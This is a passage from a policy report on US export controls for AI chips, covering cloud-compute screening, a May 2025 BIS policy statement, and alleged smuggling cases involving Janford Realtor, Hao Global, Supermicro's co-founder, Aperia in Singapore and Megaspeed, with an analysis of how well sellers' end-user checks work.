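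Providers have to infer more to distinguish training from other uses. Large training runs tend to keep many chips steadily busy and constantly exchanging data, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with the number of people using it. But a scientific simulation can resemble training, and a customer who wants to avoid detection can disguise the pattern or split the work among several providers.

Without access to the customer's data and code, a provider cannot tell from these measurements whether a training run will produce a shopping assistant or a tool for military intelligence. It also cannot tell from the load on its chips whether the customer is working for somebody else. It has to ask, and SIIA said customers would be very unlikely to answer questions about their models. Cloud screening is therefore much better at finding large users than at judging their purposes.

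### The warning of May 2025

Purpose is what mattered in BIS's next step. On May 13, 2025, the same day as its guidance on chip diversion, BIS published what it called an update to its earlier advisory opinions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warned that three activities may need a license if the party involved knows that an AI model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence:

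- supplying advanced AI chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another Country Group D:5 country, or in Macau
- transferring chips that a provider already has to a new user or use, so that they can train models for such companies
- providing support or services, as an American, that may assist such training

An American engineer at a data center in Johor could therefore need a license to help a Beijing company train a model, even if no chip is shipped. The engineer would be liable only if they knew about the military or weapons use. BIS stated that condition once, above the list, and then described each activity only as training for companies from China and other D:5 countries. A cautious lawyer could easily conclude that BIS wanted firms to avoid all such work.

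The statement relied on restrictions on end uses and on support by Americans, and did not redefine renting out computing power as an export. BIS had already applied a narrower restriction of this kind to cloud services in 2009. The statement covered training models but not running finished ones.

BIS also warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List, even if they broke no rule, when they trained models for Chinese or other D:5 parties and those models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. For a cloud provider that depends on American chips, being listed could be worse than a fine because it could cut off the provider's supply. But the provider still had no duty to identify its customers. If it rented to a Chinese company without learning the purpose, it could say that it knew of no military use. BIS could answer that the provider had deliberately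 avoided finding out, but BIS would have to prove this in each case.

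## Front companies inside the United States, and orders that sellers refused

The diversion cases show how well sellers' checks work against buyers who lie. In several, including one in Florida and one in Texas, one American company sold the chips to another inside the United States before they left the country. In a third case, from Georgia, two California companies looked into a suspicious order and the sale fell through. Most of the facts in all three cases are still allegations. Only Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company are known to have pleaded guilty.

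### A sale that is not an export

A dealer in Alabama needs no export license to sell chips to a company in Florida, however powerful the chips are, because the sale is not an export.

The dealer also has no export paperwork to file. An exporter or its agent must send the government an electronic declaration for any shipment that is worth at least $2,500 or needs a license, according to *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement in the Texas case. When a company buys chips at home and exports them later, that company or its agent files the declaration. The dealer knows exactly what the goods are, but it is no longer involved when customs officers see the documents, and a smuggler can describe the goods however it likes.

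The dealer must still obey General Prohibition 10 and inquire about red flags. In its May 2025 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security recommended that sellers of AI chips get end-user certifications from domestic customers as well as foreign ones. Some resellers do this. The Florida dealer xByte Technologies has buyers of Nvidia chips acknowledge, in its *Export Compliance Certification & End-Use Statement* (2026), that American export law controls the products.

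But many of BIS's other checks, such as the headquarters test, are meant to detect foreign connections, and a domestic front company may not show any. Hsu is a naturalized American citizen who lived near Houston and owned his company, so a seller who fully traced its ownership would have found no foreign owner.

### Janford Realtor

Prosecutors say Janford Realtor, LLC, of Tampa, Florida, was a front for buying Nvidia chips and sending them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a real estate transaction. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four exports or attempted exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers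 containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China.

The indictment charges Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, who owned and controlled Janford, along with Jing Chen and Brian Raymond. Raymond's company in Alabama supplied chips to Ho and others. Tom's Hardware identifies the company as Bitworks, a distributor of AI hardware that had acquired the chips legally.

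If the charges are true, Bitworks' owner took part in the scheme, so nobody had to deceive the company and the red-flag rules would have been useless for its own sales. The rules could only have worked one step earlier, when other companies sold to Bitworks. Those companies would have seen an established distributor buying the kind of goods it normally resells. To catch the scheme, they would have had to ask who Bitworks' customer was and why a property company wanted supercomputers.

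Some sellers may have been honest. Fortune (2025) reports that the group also placed orders through a second American company. Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, describes Raymond as one of several vendors who received money that came from China. A vendor that could see the money came from China had a strong reason to ask questions.

Nvidia told reporters that its "rigorous" controls cover even resales of older chips and that it does not support or repair restricted products. However, 400 A100s, an older chip, allegedly reached China. Refusing repairs may make smuggled chips less useful, but it doesn't stop shipments. Raymond did not respond to Fortune, and Fortune could not get comments from the other three defendants. Corvex, an AI company that was about to hire Raymond, said it had no part in the alleged conduct and had withdrawn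 the offer. No plea or verdict seems to have been reported by December 2026.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The Texas investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, involved far more money. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hao Global had agreed to buy 7,032 chips. About $50 million worth reached China before agents broke up the scheme, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025).

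The Wire China identifies the seller as Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, and notes that nothing in the court papers indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Hsu's first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 baseboards (boards that each hold up to eight chips) for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina, took them to New York, and then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

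In January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 more baseboards, which cost $55.6 million in total. This time he said they were for an AI company in Thailand. In February BIS agents detained the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta. The agents had found "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

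Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. It said that its compliance program is rigorous and that it has cooperated fully with the authorities. The term "domestic sale" fits the first order better than the second, because a seller told that the end user is in Thailand knows the goods will leave the country. However, chips for Thailand needed no license at the time, so BIS would not have reviewed the order even if it had been acknowledged as an export.

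Lenovo could have learned more about Hao Global. Hsu founded the company in November 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when it began buying chips from a vacant office suite with a fake address, Covering Katy News reports. BIS later recommended checking when a customer was incorporated, but that check might have made matters worse here, because a ten-year-old company looks more respectable than a new one. A visit to the office or a call to the supposed American end user would have been a better test. Hsu did sign an acknowledgment for Lenovo that the products must stay in the United States unless the government licensed their export.

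Hao Global's bank could see more than Lenovo could. The dormant company was suddenly receiving tens of millions of dollars, partly from China and partly through Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia, and paying large sums to a computer maker. Outsiders cannot tell whether the bank reported this to the Treasury, because such reports are confidential.

On March 14, less than three weeks after the detention in Atlanta, Hao Global arranged to collect more chips from the same seller, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by another BIS agent. It is unclear whether anyone had told Lenovo about the detention. Investigators sometimes have good reason not to tell a seller, so that they can see where the next shipment goes.

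These chips went to a warehouse in New York, part of a network that prosecutors connect to the other two defendants, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong allegedly hired workers, known as "engineers". According to O'Neill, they were there to cover Nvidia's labels and barcodes with stickers for "SANDKYAN", an invented brand, while the warehouse expected them to test and inspect the goods. They got their instructions in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". Export declarations then described goods leaving for Canada as "adapters" that needed no license, and left the classification blank. The named exporter had an address at a co-working space in Colorado where nobody had heard of it.

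The tip that exposed the scheme came from outside the sales process. On May 10, 2025, agents interviewed a representative of the logistics company that ran the warehouses and learned that pallets of chips were waiting in New Jersey. The representative had seen Nvidia's name on earlier shipments, although the orders listed only the number, weight and size of the pallets. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that someone had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart". An undercover agent watched the relabeling on May 12. Agents removed the goods the next day, which was also the day BIS published its guidance on chip diversion.

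The owners thought that the undercover agent had stolen the equipment, which was worth about $30.3 million. One of the alleged conspirators offered $1 million for its return but wanted an inspection first. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data center company, allegedly sent six people to inspect it, at least four of them employees, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. They counted the boxes, the money arrived in an account that the government had set up, and three trucks came for the equipment the next morning. BIS then openly detained all of it.

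Fox also quotes messages in which Yuan's colleagues and others allegedly worked out what to tell BIS. They discussed which company to present as the seller to Yuan's company, and which contracts, purchase orders and invoices they would have to fill in afterward. One candidate was a shell company that they did not expect to survive close scrutiny, so they considered building it a simple website. Yuan warned that the dates would not match and that the manipulation would be obvious. If the messages are authentic, the group found it easy to produce the documents that a dealer normally asks for, but worried that BIS might obtain a Singapore company's bank transfer records, which only a bank or an investigator can get.

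In a smaller shipment, a Massachusetts retailer sold 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, to a company in Singapore. The chips went to the Virginia office of Yuan's company, addressed to a second Colorado company. A careful seller might have noticed that the buyer, the recipient and the delivery address were in three different places, which plainly called for an explanation. BIS found the chips because an employee in the Virginia office was secretly helping its agents. After agents visited the warehouse where the chips went next, the declared destination changed from Germany to Taiwan. As of early March 2026, prosecutors had not charged the retailer.

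By then Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston. Hsu had agreed to cooperate with the authorities and was due to be sentenced on February 18, 2026, but no sentence seems to have been reported since. Lawyers for Hsu and Hao Global declined to comment, according to KEDT (2025).

### Two orders for Thailand

In the third case, the servers never shipped. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China through Thailand. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* does not name the companies involved. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* connects the case to servers made by Supermicro, whose cofounder faces charges in a separate case. The complaints are accusations, and all three defendants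 are presumed innocent.

In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, supposedly for a company in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a license for export to China. English signed a certification that the servers were not going to China or to any other country with heightened export requirements.

In January 2024, three months after the order, the server maker had not yet completed its own compliance review. English paid more than $20 million toward the order that month. While discussing the review by email, English asked the server maker to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The server maker replied that Zheng's firm was based in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company on the email. It added that American companies could not sell to businesses or end users headquartered in China. In early February the chip's designer tried and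 failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale did not go through.

The staff who read that email noticed a red flag, as BIS asks sellers to do, but English had revealed it by mistake. A more careful smuggler would have left Zheng off the email, and the server maker would have had only the certification and the Thai company's documents. The designer tried to confirm that the end user was real, a check that did not depend on such a mistake. It is unclear whether the server maker would have canceled the order without that check.

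In April 2024 English went back to the same server maker with an order for 500 servers for a second Thai company, and signed another end-user certification. That deal also failed. The Justice Department does not explain why, but the server maker had reason to be suspicious because it had already seen English's first Thai customer fail a check.

Text messages suggest that the defendants had little regard for the paperwork. In June 2023, Kelly told the others that "they" wanted more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue. English replied, "I fake these weeks ago."

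### How much the refusals prove

Nvidia told CRN that the complaint "shows that our due diligence process works well", because the would-be smugglers never got its chips. That claim is fair for these two orders, since the buyer had money and the sellers gave up a $170 million sale. According to The Daily Signal, the complaint records that Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off federal law enforcement, which the general export rules did not require. Without those tips, there might have been no prosecution.

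The case provides much less evidence about how often screening works. Companies seldom publish the orders they refuse, and these became public only because prosecutors filed charges two years later. Nobody outside the industry knows how many suspicious orders sellers turn away, how many they accept, or how many of the rejected buyers were honest. To the seller, English might have looked like a disorganized reseller with a Chinese business partner and a customer who was slow to answer. The case looks like smuggling because of the text messages, which investigators obtained later.

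Other sellers seem to have accepted a similar story. In late September 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of hardware to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Lui allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming end users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment. Prosecutors say his company took in more than $176 million from the scheme in 2024, the year both of English's orders failed.

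Refused buyers can also keep trying. In March 2024, a month after the chip designer's failed check, Kelly allegedly drafted a message seeking partners who could find customers or act as a "pass through" for buyers in China. Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China. The message suggests that the three men had not given up, but the Justice Department's announcement does not describe any chips that they got from someone else.

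A simple calculation shows how much persistence can matter. Suppose that each dealer refuses 60 percent of smugglers' orders, and that a smuggler approaches up to four dealers. The chance that all four refuse is:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

The smuggler therefore gets the servers about 87 percent of the time, even though dealers refuse most of the orders. If each dealer refuses 90 percent of orders, a smuggler succeeds 34 percent of the time with four dealers and 65 percent of the time with ten.

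These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is not quite right. A smuggler learns from a refusal which document to improve, and that raises the chance of success at the next dealer. But dealers may share a supplier. If Nvidia reviews large orders placed with several server makers, a buyer who fails its check at one may fail again at the next. This is probably the best argument for having both the chip designer and the server maker screen end users. Screening by the designer helps much less with chips that a distributor already has in stock, as Bitworks allegedly did, because the designer may never learn the final buyer's name.

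## False end users in Singapore and Thailand: the server-maker cases

Prosecutors in Singapore say that local buyers lied to three server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, about who would use the servers. Prosecutors in New York say that Supermicro's co-founder helped a buyer in Southeast Asia deceive the company's compliance staff. A check that catches a lying customer may fail if a senior executive helps the customer pass it.

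### The Singapore prosecution

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip. On February 26, 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Alan Wei was the chief executive of Aperia, a group of technology companies, and Aaron Woon was its head of sales. The third man, Li Ming, was connected with a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, in April 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

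Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese computer maker Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. They allegedly made this claim in an end-use and end-user certification form, according to CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that Li allegedly told Supermicro in November 2023 that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, and that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others.

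In March 2025 prosecutors told a court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). In November 2026 they charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, for more than $100 million in total, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. If so, Aperia was reselling servers in batches averaging about 22 while its executives were assuring manufacturers that the group would use what it bought. The average price was roughly $109,000, less than half the price of a server with eight H100s, so many of the 917 were probably less powerful. The Singapore authorities say only that the servers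 may have contained Nvidia chips.

The servers went on to Malaysia. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reports that Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, did not know whether the servers had stayed there and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information. News reports of the later charges do not say that prosecutors have traced any of the servers to China.

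Prosecutors may not need to prove where the servers ended up or that anyone broke American export law, because the alleged crime is the lie to the supplier. Shanmugam described the investigation as independent of the US controls. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, so a buyer who gives a false end-user certificate risks severe punishment even if it gets the goods. This weakens one argument for deputizing sellers, that nobody can punish the people abroad who organize a diversion.

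The November charges use anti-money-laundering law to treat the servers themselves as proceeds of crime, which prosecutors accuse Superphi and NJ Global Financial of acquiring. Police say the two companies had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were linked to false statements by Aperia. Reasonable grounds to believe sounds easier to prove than the knowledge that General Prohibition 10 requires. Prosecutors also accuse Wei of putting S$38 million (US$29 million) of criminal proceeds into a S$55 million house.

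Wei denies all 11 charges, which his lawyers called "misconceived". They also asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux" and said the sales involved several countries' rules, according to The Straits Times. Changing export rules might explain a mistake about whether a sale needed a license, but they are a weaker excuse for a false statement about who would use a server, if Wei made one. By December 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, and no court seems to have convicted any of them. Shi, whose lawyer says he is cooperating, is due back in court on January 4, 2027.

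Singapore's prosecutors do not blame Dell, Supermicro, Asus or Nvidia, according to Reporter.gr's *Σιγκαπούρη*. Little is public about what the server makers checked before they sold. If Li said the servers would be leased out, as alleged, the sellers had reason at least to ask who would rent them, because a company with that plan should be able to answer. Calling Luxuriate Your Life to confirm that Li worked there might not have helped, because press reports describe him as the company's controller and he might have answered the call himself.

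### An arrest in California

Greg Lui, the Los Angeles-area dealer whom prosecutors charged in September 2026, allegedly deceived server makers in much the same way from inside the United States. Agents arrested him on October 1, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). His company, EarthMade Computer, allegedly bought servers from American manufacturers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The FBI says the Chinese government was the buyer.

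*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the $176 million EarthMade took in during 2024 came from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Shipping companies have little use for servers, so payments this large should have looked odd. EarthMade's bank could see where the money came from, but the manufacturers received their payments from EarthMade and may never have seen its source.

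Lui faces charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. No plea seems to have been reported. According to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, Lui allegedly obtained 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. That is roughly $281,000 per server, a useful price for judging other orders.

### The Supermicro indictment

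On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, a board member and the senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme as follows:

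1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers in its own name.
2. The defendants and those executives prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the orders.
3. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1.
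4. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes, and then sent them to China.
5. The defendants filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, nonworking replicas that inspectors were supposed to take for the real ones.

According to the indictment, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not say how much of that went to China in all, but they allege that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, was assembled in the United States and diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If the allegations are true, the total value of the diverted servers is between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

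The timing of the $510 million suggests that the smugglers were rushing, possibly to finish before the AI Diffusion Rule required licenses for Thailand. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies Company-1 as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and cites import records that show OBON's purchases of AI servers climbing steeply in April and May 2025. The rule was about to take effect, and BIS had not yet said that it would drop it.

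### What Supermicro's compliance staff saw

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious of Company-1 long before the indictment. Sales to the company rose quickly, reaching nearly $100 million in the quarter ending June 2024. That October, the staff paused shipments and began an audit. They paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold, and the $510 million wave began the same month. They ordered another review that summer.

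Red flags therefore led to questions, but the alleged scheme continued because insiders helped answer them. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds removed. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center space for the servers.

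In August 2025, Supermicro's auditors came to check a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Sun allegedly sent photos and videos of the dummy servers to one of the auditors, who was "off-site enjoying entertainment" that Company-1 had paid for, KEYT reports. Several days later, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and the hold was still in effect when prosecutors brought the charges. It is unclear what prompted the request.

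The defendants allegedly tried the same deception on the government. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker unpacked dummy servers, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them and their boxes, and repacked them in Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. An inspector who compared the stickers with a list of serial numbers might have found nothing wrong, but switching on a few randomly chosen machines would have exposed the dummies.

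Supermicro also had warnings from outside the company. In December 2024, The Information reported that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to Gao and Hawkins. *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) reports that on March 6, 2025, Singapore's prosecutors accused Wei and Woon of defrauding Supermicro. By the time its compliance staff lifted the April hold, Supermicro knew that another customer in the region had been accused of lying to it about end users.

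Banking law requires independent tests of compliance programs, but the general export rules do not specify who may release a held order or choose an auditor. Supermicro could have kept sales executives out of both decisions without a new rule. That would have made the alleged scheme harder to run, although even a well-chosen auditor can accept hospitality from a customer.

### How the defendants and Supermicro respond

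Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial was set for November 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. No verdict seems to have been reported by early December. Chang was still a fugitive as of October.

Sun pleaded guilty that month to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The plea is good evidence that a diversion scheme existed and that someone tried to hide it from investigators. A jury would still have to decide what Liaw knew or did.

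Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. In August 2026 it reported that an independent review found that its current senior management did not know of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That finding does not cover Liaw, who was a senior vice president and director until March.

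Supermicro may not be able to separate itself from Liaw so easily, because an employee's knowledge can count as the company's. Supermicro can reply that the defendants hid the scheme from its compliance team, which prosecutors also describe as a target of the deception. But the company also benefited. About 5% of its revenue from 2024 to 2025 came from Company-1, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). With that much revenue at stake, a compliance officer who wanted to keep a hold in place would have needed strong support from senior management.

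### What outsiders could learn about OBON

Unnamed people identified OBON to Bloomberg and said that some of the servers went to Alibaba. US authorities have not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. Alibaba says it has no business relationship with OBON or Supermicro and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Bloomberg could not reach OBON, whose listed phone number was disconnected.

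Thai company records would have given a seller some reason to hesitate. According to Thairath Online, OBON registered in 2018 as a wholesaler that imports and exports computers and parts, with a single director and capital of 100 million baht (roughly $3 million). Its purchases from Supermicro came to about 800 times that amount. Registered capital is a poor measure of what a company can borrow, but OBON's line of business was a better reason for doubt, because a wholesaler normally buys servers to resell them and OBON was supposed to be the end user.

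Other public facts made OBON look respectable. In May 2024 it announced that it would put Nvidia servers in a small data center in Bangkok to launch Siam AI Cloud, a national AI project. Siam AI later became Nvidia's first official cloud partner in Thailand and hosted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Siam AI's chief executive had previously run OBON. A seller who searched for OBON in late 2024 would have found a company linked to a project that Nvidia had publicly endorsed. Siam AI says it had no part in any smuggling, and its relationship with OBON today is unclear.

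### Comparing the order with the buyer's electricity

Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the about 100 megawatts of data center space needed to run the servers it bought. Nvidia disagrees, and a spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* said that the United States stands to gain when a young company in a friendly country plans to expand, and that such plans are not a "red flag".

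The officials' figure is easy to check. Neither the prosecutors nor the press reports say how many servers OBON's $2.5 billion bought, but Lui's order suggests a price of about $281,000 for a server with H100s. If each has eight chips and draws about 10 kilowatts, the servers would need:

$2,500,000,000 ÷ $281,000 ≈ 8,900 servers

8,900 × 10 kilowatts = 89 megawatts

Cooling and other equipment might add a quarter, for a total of about 111 megawatts. OBON also allegedly bought servers with the newer B200 chip, which use more power but cost more. If every server cost $500,000 and drew 14 kilowatts, the total would be 5,000 servers drawing about 88 megawatts with cooling. The officials' estimate of 100 megawatts is reasonable under either assumption.

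Supermicro did not need to estimate any of this, because it knew how many servers it had sold to OBON and how much power each one used. The same method, with H100 prices, shows what it could have worked out at different times:

| Purchases by Company-1 | Value | Servers | Power with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter ending June 2024 | Nearly $100 million | About 360 | About 4 megawatts |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million | About 1,800 | About 23 megawatts |
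| All of 2024 and 2025 | About $2.5 billion | About 8,900 | About 111 megawatts |

The first quarter's purchases could have fit in a fairly small data center. The $510 million wave of purchases needed another 23 megawatts within about three weeks. By the end, OBON would have needed a large share of Thailand's operating AI data center capacity, which totaled only a few hundred megawatts. A seller that reviews each order separately could miss this, so it has to keep a running total for each customer. Even a running total can fall short if the buyer splits its purchases among several sellers, because each seller sees only its own sales.

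Nvidia had less information than Supermicro, because it sold the chips to the server maker. But it claimed credit for stopping Tommy Shad English's orders for Thailand, so it evidently examines some of the buyers that server makers bring to it. It is not public whether Nvidia examined OBON. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Nvidia whether its board had reviewed the company's customer checks since the indictment.

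Such comparisons can mislead when they use sales figures for whole countries. Nvidia once billed 22 percent of a quarter's sales to Singapore, but Singapore's government said that products physically delivered there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, as The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* reports. Someone who compared the billing figure with Singapore's power supply would have wrongly inferred a huge diversion, when most of those sales were only billed there. The OBON calculation is sounder because the servers were supposed to be in Southeast Asia.

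Nvidia's argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to orders. Good chips are scarce and data centers take a long time to build, so an honest startup may order servers before it has anywhere to put them. Nvidia adds that lenders accept its servers as collateral, which can help a startup raise money for a building. Turning away every customer without spare power capacity would favor large companies that already have it.

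The argument is much weaker once the servers have arrived. Idle servers earn nothing and lose value as newer chips come out, so a startup has little reason to keep thousands of them in a warehouse. Nvidia also treats a red flag as a ban, when it only means that the seller should get an explanation. A growth plan can be a good explanation if the buyer has a site and an electricity contract. However, BIS published its red flag about data center power only in May 2025, around the time the $510 million wave ended.

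Somebody at Supermicro seems to have asked about capacity anyway, because forging leases would otherwise have had little point. The mistake was to accept the leases without confirming them with the building owners. A seller could avoid much of the dispute by taking a startup's order but shipping only as many servers as the buyer can already power. OBON would then have had to show a working electricity supply before each delivery. That is much harder to fake than a lease, unless Chang had also chosen the inspector.

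## Megaspeed and the checks made after delivery

A seller that ships only as many servers as the buyer can power has to inspect the site again after each delivery. Nvidia made such visits to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power and was for a time Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. In November 2025 Nvidia said that Megaspeed's chips were where they should be. A year later the US government blacklisted Megaspeed because of the risk that it would divert advanced chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and by early December 2026 prosecutors did not seem to have charged anyone in the case.

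### An offshoot of a gaming company

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It later separated from 7Road and changed its name. Its founder, Alice Huang, was little known in the industry and is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Megaspeed nevertheless won Nvidia's approval as a partner within four days of its creation. In 2024 it committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia hardware within a year.

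By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 chips. These figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that Bloomberg reviewed, as summarized in Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). More than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell line, then Nvidia's newest. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to require licenses for Southeast Asia. OBON's imports also rose in those weeks. The rush alone proves little, because an honest cloud company would also prefer to buy before a license requirement began.

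Ownership was the harder question for a seller. Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. If that is right, the headquarters test did not apply, at least after 7Road gave up its stake. But a Chinese company was using the same branding as Megaspeed and advertising jobs near Shanghai working on restricted Nvidia chips. US investigators have therefore also asked whether Megaspeed is Chinese in practice. Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* describes New York Times reporting that Aivres Systems, a subsidiary of a sanctioned Chinese company, sold Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

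### The inquiry and the no-sell list

BIS opened its inquiry in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint Commerce and Justice Department statement described by MeriTalk. In June, US agents and Singapore authorities carried out a site check and questioned Alice Huang. The Singapore police also took her passport, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The check did not establish where the chips were. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said they had never entered the country, The Korea Times reports.

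Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list the same month. Jensen Huang later told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, added the company after Nvidia ran into obstacles during some of its inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Megaspeed admitted the government's inspectors but not all of Nvidia's.

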